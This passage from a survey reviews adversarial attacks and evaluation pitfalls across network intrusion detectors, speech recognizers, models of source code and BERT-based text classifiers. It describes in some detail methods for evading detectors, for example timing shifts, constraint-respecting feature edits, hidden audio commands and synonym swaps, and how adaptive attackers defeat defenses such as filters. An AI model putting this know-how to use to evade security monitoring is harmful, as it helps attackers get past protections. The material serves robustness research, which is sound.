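Building every app would have been impractical. The study consists of 379,680 attack evaluations, including those from experiments that used REPLICANT to harden detectors, and each evaluation covers a whole set of apps. At 100 seconds per build, building even one app from each evaluation would take a single computer more than 14 months. Testing a sample would take much less time. Scano and colleagues ran 50 modified apps per attack for four minutes each, which takes less than a day on one phone.

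## Rules that network traffic and tabular records must obey

Researchers who test network intrusion detectors, which label traffic as malicious or benign, often accept a modified record as realistic if it obeys domain constraints, the rules that every real record must satisfy. This lets them skip the equivalent of building and running a modified Android app, which is necessary to find out whether the app still works. Checking constraints also works for other tabular data, such as loan applications.

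### How packets become records

Many traffic detectors work on records of connections instead of raw packets. Zeek, a network monitoring program, writes a record for each connection with the addresses, ports, duration, and numbers of packets and bytes in each direction. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, trained one botnet detector on such records and another on summaries of them. For the second, they grouped a computer's connections by port over one minute and calculated totals, minimums and maximums, which gave 756 features.

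These calculations make the features depend on one another. In an invented example, a computer makes three connections to one port and sends 500, 700 and 1,800 bytes. The total is 3,000, the minimum 500 and the maximum 1,800. If an attack changes only the total, raising it to 5,000, the features describe impossible traffic, because three connections with that minimum and maximum can send at most 4,100 bytes.

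The usual rules fall into four groups:

- Fixed features are outside the attacker's control. Chernikova and Oprea let the attacker change 432 of the 756 features, those that describe sent traffic.
- Ranges limit a single value. For example, they capped packets at 1,500 bytes.
- Types restrict the kind of value. The number of connections must be whole, and a connection that uses TCP cannot also be marked as UDP.
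- Relations link several features. Total bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection.

Some rules follow from arithmetic or from network protocols. Others come from the training data, such as a rule that no connection can last longer than the longest one recorded. Rules drawn from the data can exclude traffic that an attacker could easily send, and the evaluation then overstates the detector's robustness.

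### Repairing an impossible record

Chernikova and Oprea also trained a detector that flags malicious web domains from a company's traffic logs. They attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's gradient method, a standard attack from image research. The table shows part of one altered record, for a domain that a single computer had contacted.

| Feature | Original | After the attack | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
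| Computers contacting the domain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections | 15 | 233.56 | 233.56 |
| Average connections per computer | 15 | 59.94 | 233.56 |
| Received/sent bytes, average | 8.27 | 204.01 | 204.01 |
| Received/sent bytes, maximum | 8.27 | 240.02 | 204.01 |
| Received/sent bytes, minimum | 8.27 | 119.12 | 204.01 |

With one computer, the average number of connections must equal the total, and the average, maximum and minimum ratios must be the same. The repair keeps the number of connections and the average ratio, and recalculates the rest. The repaired record is still impossible because it has 233.56 connections, so a further rule is needed to round the number to 234.

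The gradient attack evaded the detector with 98% of malicious domains at the largest budget. When Chernikova and Oprea repaired the attack's impossible records afterwards, only 2 of 412 still evaded the detector. Their own attack, FENCE, obeys the rules throughout its search and succeeded with 98.3% of the same 412 domains. Repairing the records therefore made the detector look robust to realistic attacks, although the success rate before repair had been almost right.

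### Searching within the rules

FENCE changes one feature at a time and then updates the features that depend on it:

1. It calculates the gradient for every feature the attacker may change and picks the one with the largest effect.
2. If that feature is independent, FENCE changes it alone. If it belongs to a family of dependent features, FENCE changes the family's representative, such as the number of packets sent, and recalculates the others.
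3. If the record is now too far from the original, FENCE halves the change and tries again.
4. It repeats these steps until the detector outputs "benign" or the attack runs out of attempts.

In the record above, FENCE would raise the average number of connections together with the total, so it would calculate the next gradient from a record that obeys the relation.

Someone has to write an update procedure for each family. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) presents MoEvA2, which needs only the rules and no such procedures. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a = b becomes |a − b|.

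One of their data sets contains loans, for which the monthly installment I depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the monthly installment is $332.14. If an attack lowers the installment to $300 and changes nothing else, the penalty is 32.14 before any rescaling of the features. Also lowering the loan amount to about $9,032 brings the penalty back to zero.

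MoEvA2 simultaneously minimizes the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original record, and the sum of the penalties. It starts with copies of the original, which already satisfy the rules, then mixes and mutates them over many generations. An attack succeeds only if the model changes its decision, the distance is within the budget, and the penalties are exactly zero.

The table gives results for two neural networks as percentages of the attacked records. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a standard image attack. The repair uses a mathematical solver to look for a nearby record that obeys the rules.

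| Data | Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Loans | PGD, then repair | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | PGD with penalties | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, then repair | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD with penalties | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Botnet traffic | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

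Plain PGD gave a misleading result for the loan model, because none of the records it produced could exist and it fooled the model far less often than MoEvA2 did with records that obeyed every rule. Adding penalties to the gradient helped a little on the loan data but failed on the botnet data, where 360 relations pulled the gradient in conflicting directions.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were harder to attack than neural networks. On the botnet data, the two models were equally good at separating unmodified malicious traffic from legitimate traffic, but MoEvA2 succeeded on 5.4% of records against the forest and 100% against the network. On the loan data, it succeeded on 41.5% against the forest and 97.5% against the network.

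### Valid records that are useless to an attacker

A record can obey every rule and still not describe a practical attack. In one of Chernikova and Oprea's examples, the attacker evades the botnet detector by adding 12 connections. The log entry for such a connection shows no packets received and 87 packets sent, each of 1,292 bytes, with a correct total of 112,404 bytes. But ordinary TCP software doesn't send data until the other side has replied. The attacker would need either special software or a destination that replies, and the replies would change the features for received traffic. The original data contains a similar one-sided record, perhaps because the monitor missed part of the connection.

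In one example, FENCE raises the age of a domain's registration from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea note that an evaluator can treat this feature as fixed if it is too hard to change.

The change may also stop the attack from doing harm. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, illustrate this with Slowloris, an attack that overwhelms a web server by keeping many connections open. The original traffic has gaps of 20 to 30 seconds between packets, and the server closes any connection that sends nothing for more than 30 seconds. Only one of the three changes in the table is useful to the attacker, although all three might fool a detector.

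| Shortest gap (seconds) | Longest gap (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 24 | Impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |
| 18 | 32 | Possible, but the server closes the connection |
| 22 | 28 | Possible, and the attack still works |

Requiring the shortest gap to be no longer than the longest excludes only the impossible record. To exclude the harmless record too, the evaluator also needs to know the server's time limit, which is not in the traffic record.

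In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023), the same researchers therefore add rules for each kind of attack. For instance, the gaps between requests in a short flood must not be longer than the longest gap in any recorded flood of that kind. Such rules remove many useless records, but they are estimates from past attacks. Sending the traffic and observing its effect on the server is a more direct test.

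Many researchers have not even checked whether their altered records obey the rules. Vitorino and colleagues reviewed 98 publications and report that various studies gave altered records directly to a model without checking whether a network could carry the traffic. Claims that an altered attack still works also need checking. IDSGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to generate records, lowered detectors' accuracy from 70% to 1%. It was supposed to leave functional features unchanged, but Alatwi and Morisset (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* that it altered two of them.

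### Whether the rules protect a detector

Rules leave an attacker fewer options, so they might make a detector safer. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* on two public datasets of network records and two of images. The researchers learned the rules from the data. If a feature never occurred with a protocol in the training records, the attack could not combine them. When the attack replaced a UDP service with a TCP service, it also changed the protocol and set any features incompatible with TCP to zero.

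The attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as on images. In one test it changed an average of only about four features per record. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the rules offered no protection.

They did not run the modified attacks because, they argued, the old networks behind the data would be hard to recreate and the success of some attacks, such as gathering information, is hard to measure. Instead, they barred changes to randomly chosen features, which stood in for the features an attack needs. The success rate began to fall substantially when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and it was still just under 50% with five.

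Choosing features at random is a weak substitute for knowing which ones matter. The unrestricted attack often changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most IRC records in the data were benign. Someone attacking a web server cannot switch to IRC and still reach it. This shortcut does not explain the whole result, since a random set of five features would include the service only about one time in eight. But the features a real attacker can change may be less useful than a random set.

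Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, using one of the same data sets. They ran seven standard attacks and discarded the records that broke their rules. Up to 80.3% of the records were invalid, and for most attacks the measured severity fell by 52% to almost 100%. They concluded that earlier tests had overstated the danger and that the rules make detectors more robust.

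Most of the disagreement comes from when the researchers applied the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues enforced them during the search, while Grini and colleagues removed invalid records afterwards. Filtering shows that many reported successes were impossible, so those tests understated robustness, but it doesn't show how many valid attacks a better search would find. Four of the seven attacks produced no valid records against one type of neural network, but that doesn't establish that the network is robust, because almost all of Chernikova and Oprea's repaired records also failed against a detector that FENCE evaded easily.

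The filter may also have let impossible records through. The version that Grini and colleagues publish for TCP traffic checks the protocol, service, connection flags and binary features, but not whether totals and averages agree.

Attacks that obey rules can also work when the attacker knows less about the detector. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (Zolbayar, 2022) reports average success rates of 99% for a white-box attacker, 85% for a black-box attacker and 70% for a more restricted black-box attacker. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an average success rate of 70% for an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector.

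### Changing the packets themselves

All of these attacks are flow-level, meaning they edit records or the features calculated from them. A packet-level attack changes the packets and recalculates the features, so totals, averages and other side effects are automatically correct.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, developed such an attack for detectors that do not read packet contents. The attacker cannot query the detector and trains a substitute instead. If t is the original traffic and t̂ the modified traffic, the attack minimizes

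C′(E′(t̂)) + λL*(t̂, t), subject to t̂ ∈ M_s(t).

E′ extracts the features, C′ is the substitute's malware score, and L* is a penalty on the changes, weighted by λ. M_s(t) contains only changes meant to preserve the malicious function.

As with programs, feature extraction has no gradient, so Han and colleagues use a neural network to generate feature vectors that the substitute model classifies with low confidence. They then search for real traffic with features close to those vectors by changing the timing of packets and inserting new ones. In half of the test cases against Kitsune, a well-known intrusion detector, more than 97% of the malicious traffic evaded detection.

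An attacker may not need to insert anything. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, October 2026) describes the phantom state attack, which targets detectors for industrial networks and changes only the timing of packets. These detectors calculate features such as the packet count separately for each time window, here two seconds long. Delaying a packet due at 1.9 seconds by slightly more than 0.1 seconds moves it into the next window and changes the features of both windows. The attack makes this change only if the delay is within the connection's normal variation in timing and below a general limit.

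It needs no queries and no model of harmless traffic. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the 14 kinds of attack the researchers tested, with a limit of one second. ToN-IoT and DataSense are datasets of recorded traffic, and XGBoost is another method based on decision trees.

| Traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
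| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1 | 40.7 | 5.6 |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 5.7 | 61.4 | 7.0 |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7 | 96.3 | 84.5 |

The results for denial of service differ so much because the DataSense attacks, like Slowloris, keep connections open with few packets. Moving a packet can therefore greatly change a window or even empty it. An empty window produces no record, and part of the high success rate comes from counting such windows as evasions. This may understate the detectors' robustness, because the packets have moved to the next window, where the detector may still detect them.

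Larger delays were also easier to detect. On the backdoor traffic, a detector that looks for unusual shifts in timing missed 92% of the modified traffic when delays were capped at 0.1 seconds, and 34% when they were capped at one second.

Ennaji and colleagues changed the timestamps in recorded traffic instead of sending new packets. Their main method can also move packets earlier, which is not always possible in practice because an attacker cannot send a reply before receiving the packet it answers. A version that only delays packets avoids this problem. They did not test whether the original attack still does its damage with the new timing in either version.

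The researchers also checked whether the features in each window were arithmetically consistent. Attacks that edited the features directly failed this check in roughly 44% to 67% of windows. The phantom state attack failed in 2.6% to 15.1% of windows for the backdoor traffic, but for some DataSense attacks it failed about as often as direct editing. This is odd because its features were computed from actual lists of packets and times, so they should always be consistent. Ennaji and colleagues suggest that windows with few packets produce unusual cases, which would mean that the check rejects some traffic that can exist. Running the same check on unmodified traffic would show how often this happens.

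## Changes that must survive processing in speech and source code

Speech and source code often go through processing before a model receives them. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone alter a recording before it reaches a voice assistant, and programmers routinely run tools that reformat code. An attack counts only if it still works after this processing, a constraint that Pierazzi and colleagues call robustness to preprocessing.

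### Attacks that worked only as files

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, that trace the sound wave. An attacker can set each number freely, like a pixel in an image, and still have a playable recording. The usual steps that turn a recording into features are differentiable, so the attacker can follow the gradient from the transcript back to the sound, and the inverse feature-mapping problem hardly arises.

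Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this to make the speech recognizer DeepSpeech output any sentence they chose. Given a recording x and a target sentence t, they looked for added noise δ that minimizes

|δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ.

The loss ℓ is small when the recognizer is close to outputting t, and c sets its weight. dB_x(δ) is the noise's peak level relative to the recording's, in decibels. Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit τ and continued.

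They tried ten target sentences for each of 100 recordings, and the transcription matched the target exactly every time. The noise averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, or about 3% of its peak amplitude. That is roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet room and a person talking.

But the attack worked only when the recognizer received the file directly. After the recording was played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, the recognizer no longer transcribed the target sentence. Even random noise too weak to disturb ordinary speech recognition could defeat the attack. Carlini and Wagner could make versions that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to survive the noise and about 15 dB louder, or more than five times the amplitude, to survive compression.

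The 100% success rate is therefore a fair result for a service that accepts uploaded files, but it greatly understates how robust a device that listens through a microphone is to this attack.

### Masking and simulated rooms

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, worked on both hiding the noise and getting it through a room. To hide it, they used psychoacoustic masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each short stretch of the recording, they calculated a threshold θ_x(k) below which a listener should not hear anything added at frequency k. The attack then pays a penalty of

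max(0, p_δ(k) − θ_x(k)),

averaged over all frequencies, where p_δ(k) is the level of the noise. This lets the attack add quite strong noise where the speech covers it.

Rooms also distort sound, because it reflects off the walls and the microphone records many delayed copies. A simulator can calculate a room's impulse response r, which is what the microphone would record from a single click. Convolving a recording with r gives an estimate of how it would sound in that room. Qin and colleagues minimized the average loss over randomly generated rooms so the noise would not depend on any one of them. They used 1,000 simulated rooms to create the attacks and 100 others to test them.

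The masked recordings fooled the recognizer Lingvo every time when they were given to it as files. The table shows how often each attack produced the exact target sentence in the simulated rooms and how often listeners heard noise in the recording. Figures in brackets are for unaltered recordings in the same listening test.

| Attack | Success in simulated rooms | Listeners heard noise |
|---|---|---|
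| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 66% (19%) |
| Masking only | 0% | 23% (19%) |
| Room simulation only | 63% | 100% (6%) |
| Masking and room simulation | 50% | 83% (6%) |

Masking made the file attack almost inaudible, but it could not hide the stronger noise needed for the attack to work in rooms. The 50% rate is still high, because Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered recordings without error in the same rooms. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack did not fully work when moved from simulated rooms to real ones.

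### Real loudspeakers and microphones

*Imperio* (2019) reports attacks that worked in real rooms against a speech recognizer combining a neural network with an older statistical model. They worked at distances of a few metres and even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Attacks built using simulated rooms were more robust than those built using measurements from real ones, so the attacker did not need to know the room.

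*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) reviews attacks on speech and speaker recognition according to how the sound reaches the system. Of the twelve attacks in its tables that leave a recording sounding clean to people, three worked over the air, at distances of up to about two metres. One worked over a telephone network, but it could only cause errors, not produce a chosen sentence. The review's text also lists Qin and colleagues' attack as working over the air, but its table lists it as working only with files, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' own account.

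One of the three, Devil's Whisper, hid commands in music, and 98% of them worked against commercial assistants. However, *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attack could fail depending on the volume, the distance or the brand of loudspeaker.

Attacks on newer models are still unreliable when played through real loudspeakers. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) tested attacks played through a portable loudspeaker and recorded with a laptop. The attack used more than 700 simulated rooms, random shifts in time, and a filter that imitates cheap audio equipment. In the best case, 4 of 10 playings of the same recording produced the exact target sentence, and the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the target sentence) was 9%. Without room simulation,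 the attack never succeeded and the error rate was 87%.

Masking unexpectedly helped, since the full method never produced the exact sentence without it. This may be because the masked recording was optimized for longer. The algorithm tightened the masking only after the attack had succeeded in every simulated room, and creating the masked recording took 11.5 hours, compared with one hour for the unmasked one. The masked recording still sounded noisy.

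All of these attacks need access to the model, or to a substitute on which the attack also works. Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks optimized for one speech model almost never worked on another, even when both had the same design, training data and random seed. They attributed this to small random differences in how graphics processors run the training.

### Filters as a defense

A defender might exploit this fragility by processing the sound to remove an attack. Hussain and colleagues used it to detect attacks. Their system, WaveGuard, transcribes each recording before and after transforming the audio, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. It reliably detected four existing attacks, including the version that Qin and colleagues had made robust to room acoustics.

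They then tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs the attack around it. This attacker minimizes

c|δ|² + ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t),

so that both transcripts contain the target sentence. The table shows how loud the noise was when detection accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Fooling the recognizer without any defense took noise of −45.3 dB.

| Transformation | Noise level at which detection failed |
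|---|---|
| Filtering out some frequencies | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding the sound values | −36.7 dB |
| Lowering and restoring the sampling rate | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | −16.7 dB |
| Mel extraction and inversion | −15.1 dB |

Filtering seemed to detect attacks well, but an adaptive attacker could evade it with almost no difficulty. Linear predictive coding and Mel inversion, the two transformations at the bottom of the table, rebuild the sound from a compact description of the features that matter for hearing speech. With noise of −29.4 dB, WaveGuard still had an accuracy of 86% with linear predictive coding and 95.5% with Mel inversion. Defeating them took noise that a listener would easily notice, so they provided some protection against an attacker whose changes must go unheard.

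An adaptive test can also be too weak and overstate a defense's robustness. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) showed that four simple transformations failed against adaptive attacks and proposed a detector that seemed to resist them. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording alone and compares the result with the corresponding part of the full transcript. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a stronger attack that optimizes the noise for several cutting points at once. According to Hussain and colleagues, this attack fooled the detector every time with very little extra noise.

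The same error affects tests of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared older attacks with a new one. The new attack converts speech into features that represent its sounds, changes them slightly, and turns them back into speech with a vocoder, a neural network that generates audio. It does not add noise directly. The table gives word error rates in percent for a small version of Whisper. PGD is the image attack adapted to sound, and the muting attack is meant to make Whisper output nothing.

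| Attack | No defense | Low-pass filter | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| PGD | 61.1 | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| Muting | 99.5 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Changed features and vocoder | 75.4 | 68.4 | 71.3 |

A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, almost completely undid the muting attack. Many speech systems already apply such a filter. Against a system whose filter has the same effect, the attack would do little in use, despite the 99.5% error rate. But the 7.5% figure does not show that the filter makes Whisper robust, because the attack was optimized without the filter. Hussain and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who knew about the filter could get around it with little extra effort.

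The vocoder attack provides more direct evidence because it survived both defenses, even though it was also created without access to them. Speech rebuilt by the vocoder remained intelligible. Without the attack, the rebuilt recordings gave an error rate of only 6.6%, and people who transcribed the attacked recordings got 5.5% of words wrong. An evaluation using only PGD and muting would have greatly overstated the robustness of the adversarially trained model.

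Liao and colleagues also played 100 attacked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered recordings. The attack only has to garble the transcript, which is much easier than producing a chosen sentence, so the result looks far better than Protopopov's. This difference in aims may also explain why the attack worked on other recognizers, contrary to what Abdullah and colleagues had found. The playback test covered three speakers, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed.

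### Disguising a programmer's style

Authorship attribution tries to identify who wrote a program from habits such as indentation, variable names and choice of loops. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) attacked two such systems by rewriting C++ programs with 36 automatic transformations. Some replace a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop, and others change the commands that print output, switch to a larger number type or move a block of code into its own function.

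A single rewrite often leaves the classifier's score unchanged, so a search that looks only one step ahead gets stuck. Quiring and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, in which each node is a version of the program and each branch is a rewrite. The search tries sequences of up to five rewrites, submits the resulting programs to the classifier and records the scores along each path. It then makes the rewrite with the best average score and starts again from there. The attack is black-box but needs the classifier's scores.

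The data came from 204 programmers who had solved the same eight problems in a programming contest. Before the attack, the two systems correctly identified the author of 90% and 88% of programs. The attack caused them to misidentify the author of 99% of the programs they had previously got right, usually by changing fewer than five lines. Imitating a particular programmer was harder, and with two samples of that person's code, the attack succeeded 77% of the time against one system and 81% against the other.

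Every rewritten program still gave the correct output on the contest's test data. This is good evidence that the changes preserve behavior, but not proof, because one transformation replaces strings of any length with a fixed 1,000-character buffer, which could fail on longer input. Fifteen people with programming experience tried to tell rewritten files from originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 90 judgments, the difference could be due to chance.

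Quiring and colleagues deliberately did not change the code's layout. A classifier that used only layout identified 27.5% of programmers, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool was applied to the code. Anyone can therefore hide their layout habits without a special attack, and a defender who formats all code first would undo most attacks that rely on layout. The researchers formatted every program before training the two systems, so their 99% result does not depend on spaces or brackets.

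Formatting differs from detecting that a sound is fragile, because it can remove a whole kind of change. Suppose a processing step g satisfies

g(T(z)) = g(z)

for every change T of some kind. A model that receives only g(z) then gives the same answer whichever of these changes the attacker makes, even if the attacker knows about g. A perfect formatter would do this for layout, much as Unicode normalization does for some look-alike characters. The protection stops there, as the rewritten loops show. A low-pass filter likewise removes sound above a certain frequency, but leaves the attacker everything below it.

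### Renaming variables

Consistently renaming a local variable does not change what a program does. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) used this to mislead code2vec, a neural network that suggests a name for a piece of code. The network correctly labelled a sorting routine "sort" with 98.5% confidence, but renaming the variable "array" to "ttypes" made it predict "contains" with 99.97% confidence.

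The attack uses the gradient to rank possible variable names, tries the most promising ones and checks the model's answer. Renaming one variable caused an error in 94% of the cases that code2vec had previously got right. Random names succeeded 66% of the time with the same number of attempts, so many of the errors could be caused without using the gradient.

The table compares several defenses. The F1 scores are for unmodified code that the original model got right, so that model scores 100 by definition.

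| Defense | Robust accuracy (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 69 | 95 |
| Masking a suspicious name | 74 | 98 |
| Hiding all variable names | 100 | 80 |
| Retraining without variable names | 100 | 90 |

Hiding every name satisfies the condition above, so no choice of name can change the model's answer. This is a stronger result than the 74% for masking only suspicious names, because that method depends on recognizing which names are suspicious. But hiding every name also removes information the model needs for ordinary code.

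Odd names make renaming attacks conspicuous. In one of Yefet and colleagues' examples, the attack changes "destination" to "scsqbhj", which a code reviewer would probably question. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) introduced ALERT, which chooses names that fit the surrounding code. People who did not know which attack had produced each example consistently judged ALERT's changes natural and those of an earlier attack, MHM, unnatural.

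Requiring natural names limits the attacker's choices, and *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found a trade-off between naturalness and attack success. Tests that allow any name may therefore understate a model's robustness where people review the code. If nobody reads the code, a strange name matters little to the attacker, although software may still detect it. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) measured how surprising altered code was compared with ordinary code, and renaming was the only change tested that made it more surprising.

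Recent tests of language models use more realistic names. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair faulty programs, renames only one item per program, using a name chosen by a language model. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) removes names or makes them misleading in stages, without searching for the most damaging ones. Performance generally fell, and the models' answers often followed the meaning of the misleading names instead of what the code did. Neither different prompts nor fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) solved the problem. The effect was smaller when a model had to infer a variable's type and could do so from nearby code.

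These results are evidence that renaming also works with ordinary names and on newer networks. They also suggest that hiding all names would still have a serious drawback as a defense, because current models perform worse without them.

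## Synonym substitution and the preservation of meaning

Replacing a word in a sentence, unlike renaming a variable in a program, can change the meaning. Attacks that swap words for synonyms therefore rely on approximate checks of meaning, and researchers have repeatedly found that sentences whose meaning has changed can pass these checks.

### TextFooler step by step

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* BERT is a neural network that Google pre-trained on a large amount of text, and that other developers train further on labelled examples to make a classifier. TextFooler is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores. It works in four steps:

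1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label falls. The importance of word w_i in text X is I_i = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w_i), where F_y is the score of the correct label y. If the deletion alone changes the answer, the rise in the new label's score counts too. The attack ignores function words such as "the".
2. For the most important word, it collects the 50 nearest words in an embedding space, where each word is a vector. The developers of this space pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. Nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
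3. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech, such as a noun for a verb. It then puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. Candidates that make the two vectors too different are dropped as well.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence vectors most similar, and stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers the score of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word.

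TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" a score of 0.95 for a review that praises the makers of a film for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". If deleting "riveting" lowers the score to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.35. Replacing it with "gripping" keeps the meaning and the label and might lower the score to 0.80, while "baffling" turns the praise into a complaint and might lower the score to 0.55. If both words pass the filters, TextFooler chooses "baffling" because it lowers the score more.

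Although the scores are invented, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler did change this phrase to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and that BERT's answer went from positive to negative. More generally, a good classifier lowers its score more for a word that changes the sentiment than for a true synonym, so the attack tends to pick words that change the meaning whenever the filters allow them.

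### Three sources of candidates

PWWS (Ren et al., 2019) takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. A word has one set for each of its senses, and PWWS pools them all, so some candidates may not fit the sense used in the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to speak well of something, so "commend" is a reasonable replacement, but the pool also includes "urge" and "advocate", which are synonyms for "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something.

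Embeddings have a similar weakness, because each word has the same vector in every sentence. Jin and colleagues report an error in which "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

A masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from their surroundings, takes the sentence into account. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used BERT to propose replacements in *BERT-ATTACK*. Their attack gives BERT the whole sentence, including the word to be replaced, and takes the 48 most likely words for that position. They left the word visible because context alone may not identify it: "dog" fits "I like the cat" as well as "cat" does. A word that fits may still have a different or opposite meaning, so for sentiment tasks they used a dictionary to remove antonyms.

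Chiang and Lee checked how many candidates from each source are synonyms of the original word. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in short news articles and generated 30 candidates for each. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind, as classified by WordNet.

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Other words |
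|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Of 26,600 swaps that the PWWS attack made in 4,140 articles, about 20% replaced a word with a synonym for the sense it had in context, and 75% used a synonym for a different sense of the word.

These figures probably make the candidates look somewhat worse than they are. Software assigned each word's sense, and its mistakes would put some good substitutes in the wrong column. A word can also work in context without being a strict synonym, as "plot" does for "story" in a film review, and nobody rated the words in the last column. Still, more than 27 of 30 candidates fall in that column, so the attacks depend heavily on their filters.

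Chiang and Lee found the filters weak too. Word similarity separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but did little to separate the right sense of a word from the wrong one. The sentence encoder gave nearly the same similarity whether they replaced words with synonyms or with antonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, and the minimum that attacks require is often about 0.85 or lower.

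Li and colleagues found that giving BERT-Attack more candidate substitutes made it more successful and lowered sentence similarity by less than 2%. They concluded that the extra candidates were all reasonable. The small drop is weak evidence for this, because similarity scores from an encoder that barely reacts to antonyms would also fall only slightly with bad candidates.

### From a changed answer to a claim about robustness

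Researchers who use these attacks to show that a model is not robust rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The swap preserves the meaning of the text.
2. The correct label is therefore unchanged.
3. The model's answer has changed.
4. The model is therefore not robust.

The third step is easy to check by running the model. The first is an empirical claim, and most of the evidence against these attacks concerns it.

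A word substitution that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

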